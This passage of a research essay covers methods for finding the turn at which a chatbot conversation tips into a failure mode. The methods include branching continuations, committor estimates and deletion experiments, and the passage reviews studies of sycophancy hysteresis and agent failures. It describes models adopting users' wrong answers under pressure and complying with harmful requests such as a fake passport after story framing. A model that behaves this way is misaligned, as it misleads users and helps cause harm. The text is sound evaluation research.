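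*Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) describes the same procedure for molecules, where each trajectory counts as one toss of a biased coin. The standard error of a share q from N continuations is

√(q(1 − q)/N),

which is 0.05 when q = 0.5 and N = 100. The difference between two neighboring turns then has a standard error of 0.07. In a 20-turn conversation, chance alone would make the largest apparent jump about 0.15, so the researcher should repeat the measurement around any turn that seems decisive. The cost is considerable. If each continuation runs for up to 20 turns, one conversation needs up to 40,000 of them. Testing every fifth turn first would reduce that, but could miss a rise followed by a fall.

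It also helps to copy the transcript after every message rather than every exchange. Suppose the committor for compliance rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the user puts a request inside a story, then to 0.8 when the model gives a partial answer. The story made compliance more likely, but the partial answer tipped the conversation. The committor before the model replies is the average of its values after each possible reply. Some other possible replies to the same story would therefore have lowered it, so the tipping turn was partly due to chance.

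Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate steps of 107 failed attempts to estimate the probability of success from each step. They compared these estimates with the steps that four judge models had marked as mistakes. The probability of success didn't drop at the marked step for 66% of the labels, and only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step. Restarting from the step chosen using the estimates raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting from a step a judge had marked didn't improve it. If this also holds for dialogue, reading a transcript is a poor way to find the turn that tips a conversation.

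In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did the same within a model's written reasoning. They took ten hard math questions, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and generated 100 new continuations from every sentence. They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers that followed it with those that followed a replacement with a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that carried out a calculation.

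Interrupting the model at each sentence and making it answer at once gave a different ranking. Calculations then seemed to matter most, even though an earlier plan may have made them almost inevitable. A probe question in a chat has the same weakness, because it measures what the model would answer now rather than where the conversation is heading.

Each continuation starts from the full transcript, so this method needs no Markov assumption about the labels. It assumes that the simulated user behaves like the users of interest, and if the simulated user has private notes or a plan, the researcher must copy those too. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that sycophancy escalated on both sides in conversations with human users, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so on its next turn. Branching with such a simulated user could therefore make escalating sycophancy look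 less likely than it is with human users.

How much the choice of simulated user affects the results depends on the behavior being tested. Pulipaka and colleagues tried three simulated users and found that sycophancy rates didn't depend on which one they used. In their benchmark's other set of scenarios, though, switching from the default simulator to the strongest raised one DeepSeek model's failure rate from 17% to 42%.

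A single transcript may also tip for unusual reasons. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies transition path sampling to text. The method cuts a text, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that preserves the right probabilities. Applying it to conversations that switched modes would produce many different switches to compare. In molecular work, cuts where the committor is near 0.5 waste the fewest attempts.

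### After the user takes it back

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) reports the largest test of what brings a model back. A simulated user pushed the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over three messages, starting with "I think the answer might be" and ending with "The correct answer is definitely". The user then asked the model to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman tested seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 questions each from TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs.

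Shnaidman calls the effect "sycophancy hysteresis" and measures it as the probability of the wrong answer after the reset request, minus its probability in a fresh conversation. On average, the probability rose from 0.101 to 0.404, a difference of 0.303. Neutral histories of the same length gave −0.007, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Only mentioning the wrong answer gave 0.165, and quoting it as a claim not to be trusted gave 0.046.

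The gap varied widely across models and benchmarks. It was 0.734 for Gemma 2 2B on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.009 for Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA it was −0.058, so after the reset that model favored the wrong answer less than in a fresh conversation.

Shnaidman then compared ways of undoing the pressure. A pair counted as restored if the gap, the accuracy and three other measures all came close to their values in a fresh conversation.

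| What the model receives before the final question | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Full history and a reset request | 2 |
| Full history and the user's admission of being wrong | 2 |
| Full history and a stronger system instruction | 2 |
| Full history and a request to verify the answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary in place of the history | 11 |
| Restatement of the task in place of the history | 12 |
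| No history | 14 |

This standard is so strict that a gap of −0.058 fails it, although most developers would welcome that result. Still, the averages leave little doubt that asking a model to ignore earlier messages often works badly, at least for small models that must reply with a single letter.

Adding trusted evidence worked much better, even with the full history in place. Accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the model followed the user's wrong answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%. But Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' own answers, which came close to telling the model what to choose, so the result is an upper limit on what evidence can do. It still shows that the pressured answer isn't an absorbing state, because new text can override the old.

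### Is this hysteresis?

In physics, hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past even when present conditions are the same. For example, an iron bar can stay magnetized after the magnetic field is removed. A language model without stored memory can carry a behavioral mode from one turn to the next only through the transcript. The whole transcript is part of the model's present conditions, and it still contains the user's pressure after the user has taken it back.

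Deleting all of that text must therefore restore the model's original behavior. Shnaidman's prompt for a deleted history is almost word for word the prompt for a fresh conversation, so the 14 out of 14 result confirms only that the experiment was set up properly. A model might recover less completely in a product that stores memories between chats, because those memories could preserve some of the pressure.

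Calling this "hysteresis" claims more than that models condition on text, since a model could read the whole history, follow the reset request and show no gap. These models usually still showed one. When Shnaidman shuffled the answer letters for Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model kept choosing the content the user had argued for in 55% to 60% of cases, but it chose the old letter only about as often as chance would predict.

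But a mode also has to last, and Shnaidman measured the gap only once, immediately after the reset request. A test for a mode would follow the request with 20 turns on other subjects and, after each turn, ask the original question in a copy of the conversation. The pressure would stay in the transcript throughout, so any fading of the gap would give a timescale. Another test would raise the pressure in steps and then lower it. With true hysteresis, the model should switch to the wrong answer at one level of pressure and switch back only at a lower one.

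In five pairs with large effects, the full history left an average gap of 0.462. Deleting the strongest message reduced it to 0.408, deleting the two strongest reduced it to 0.278, and deleting all three reduced it to 0.001. Shnaidman treats this as a clear boundary, but the earlier steps look gradual, and the gap vanished only when no pressure was left. Since these are averages, individual questions may still have flipped abruptly.

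Selective deletion could also show whether a mode sustains itself. Suppose a story at turn 5 got a chatbot to comply, and it has complied for the ten turns since. The researcher deletes the story, keeps the later exchanges and continues the conversation. If the chatbot still complies, those exchanges are enough to keep it in the mode. If it returns to refusing, the story was keeping it there, and a chain that records only recent replies would misdescribe the conversation.

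Shnaidman acknowledges that the experiments can't separate the effect of the user's claims from that of the model's own earlier answers, because the history contains both. Comparing two edited histories would help, one with the user's claims and correct answers from the model, the other with neutral user messages and the model's wrong answers. Jailbreak lock-in and sycophantic spirals both require that the model's own replies affect its later behavior.

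### Cause or warning sign

A label can predict later behavior without causing it, just as a draw from one of Heckman's fixed urns can help predict later draws without changing them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behavior, models that broke a particular requirement in their first reply broke the same one again in 69.1%, 67.4% and 67.5% of cases on the next three turns. The first reply is a useful warning sign, but the rate hardly changes from turn to turn, which fits the paper's conclusion that the queries keep eliciting violations.

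Replacing a reply and continuing both versions of the conversation can show whether that reply affects later replies. Random sampling can supply the two versions. For example, Qwen refused the fake passport request in some runs and not in others by chance, so continuing both sets of runs would be a randomized experiment.

Suppose 100 conversations continue from a refusal and 100 from a compliant reply, and the user makes a new harmful request five turns later. If the model complies in 30% of the first group and 70% of the second, the earlier reply made a difference, because the 40-point gap is much larger than its standard error of about 6.5 points. If the model complies in half of each group, the earlier reply had no lasting effect on average. Part of any effect may come from the user reacting differently to a refusal. Replaying the same user messages in both groups would remove that part,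 though some messages might no longer fit the conversation.

Finding that one reply changes a conversation is not enough to show that "complying" is a mode. If it is, compliant replies with different wording should have similar effects, and a few turns later the conversations should have about the same probability of returning to refusal within a given time. If the effect depends on one phrase, the researcher has found a trigger rather than a mode.

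Researchers can also intervene inside the model, as Lu and colleagues did by steering it along the Assistant Axis. Bogdan and colleagues blocked a model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for later sentences changed. In a chat, the same technique could hide earlier concessions from the model without rewriting the transcript. However, their results from blocking attention correlated only weakly with their results from generating new continuations, at 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected, because blocking isolates a sentence's direct effect while new continuations also include its indirect effects. Blocking can also push a model into states it would never reach on its own, so researchers should confirm that editing the text also removes any mode that blocking removes.
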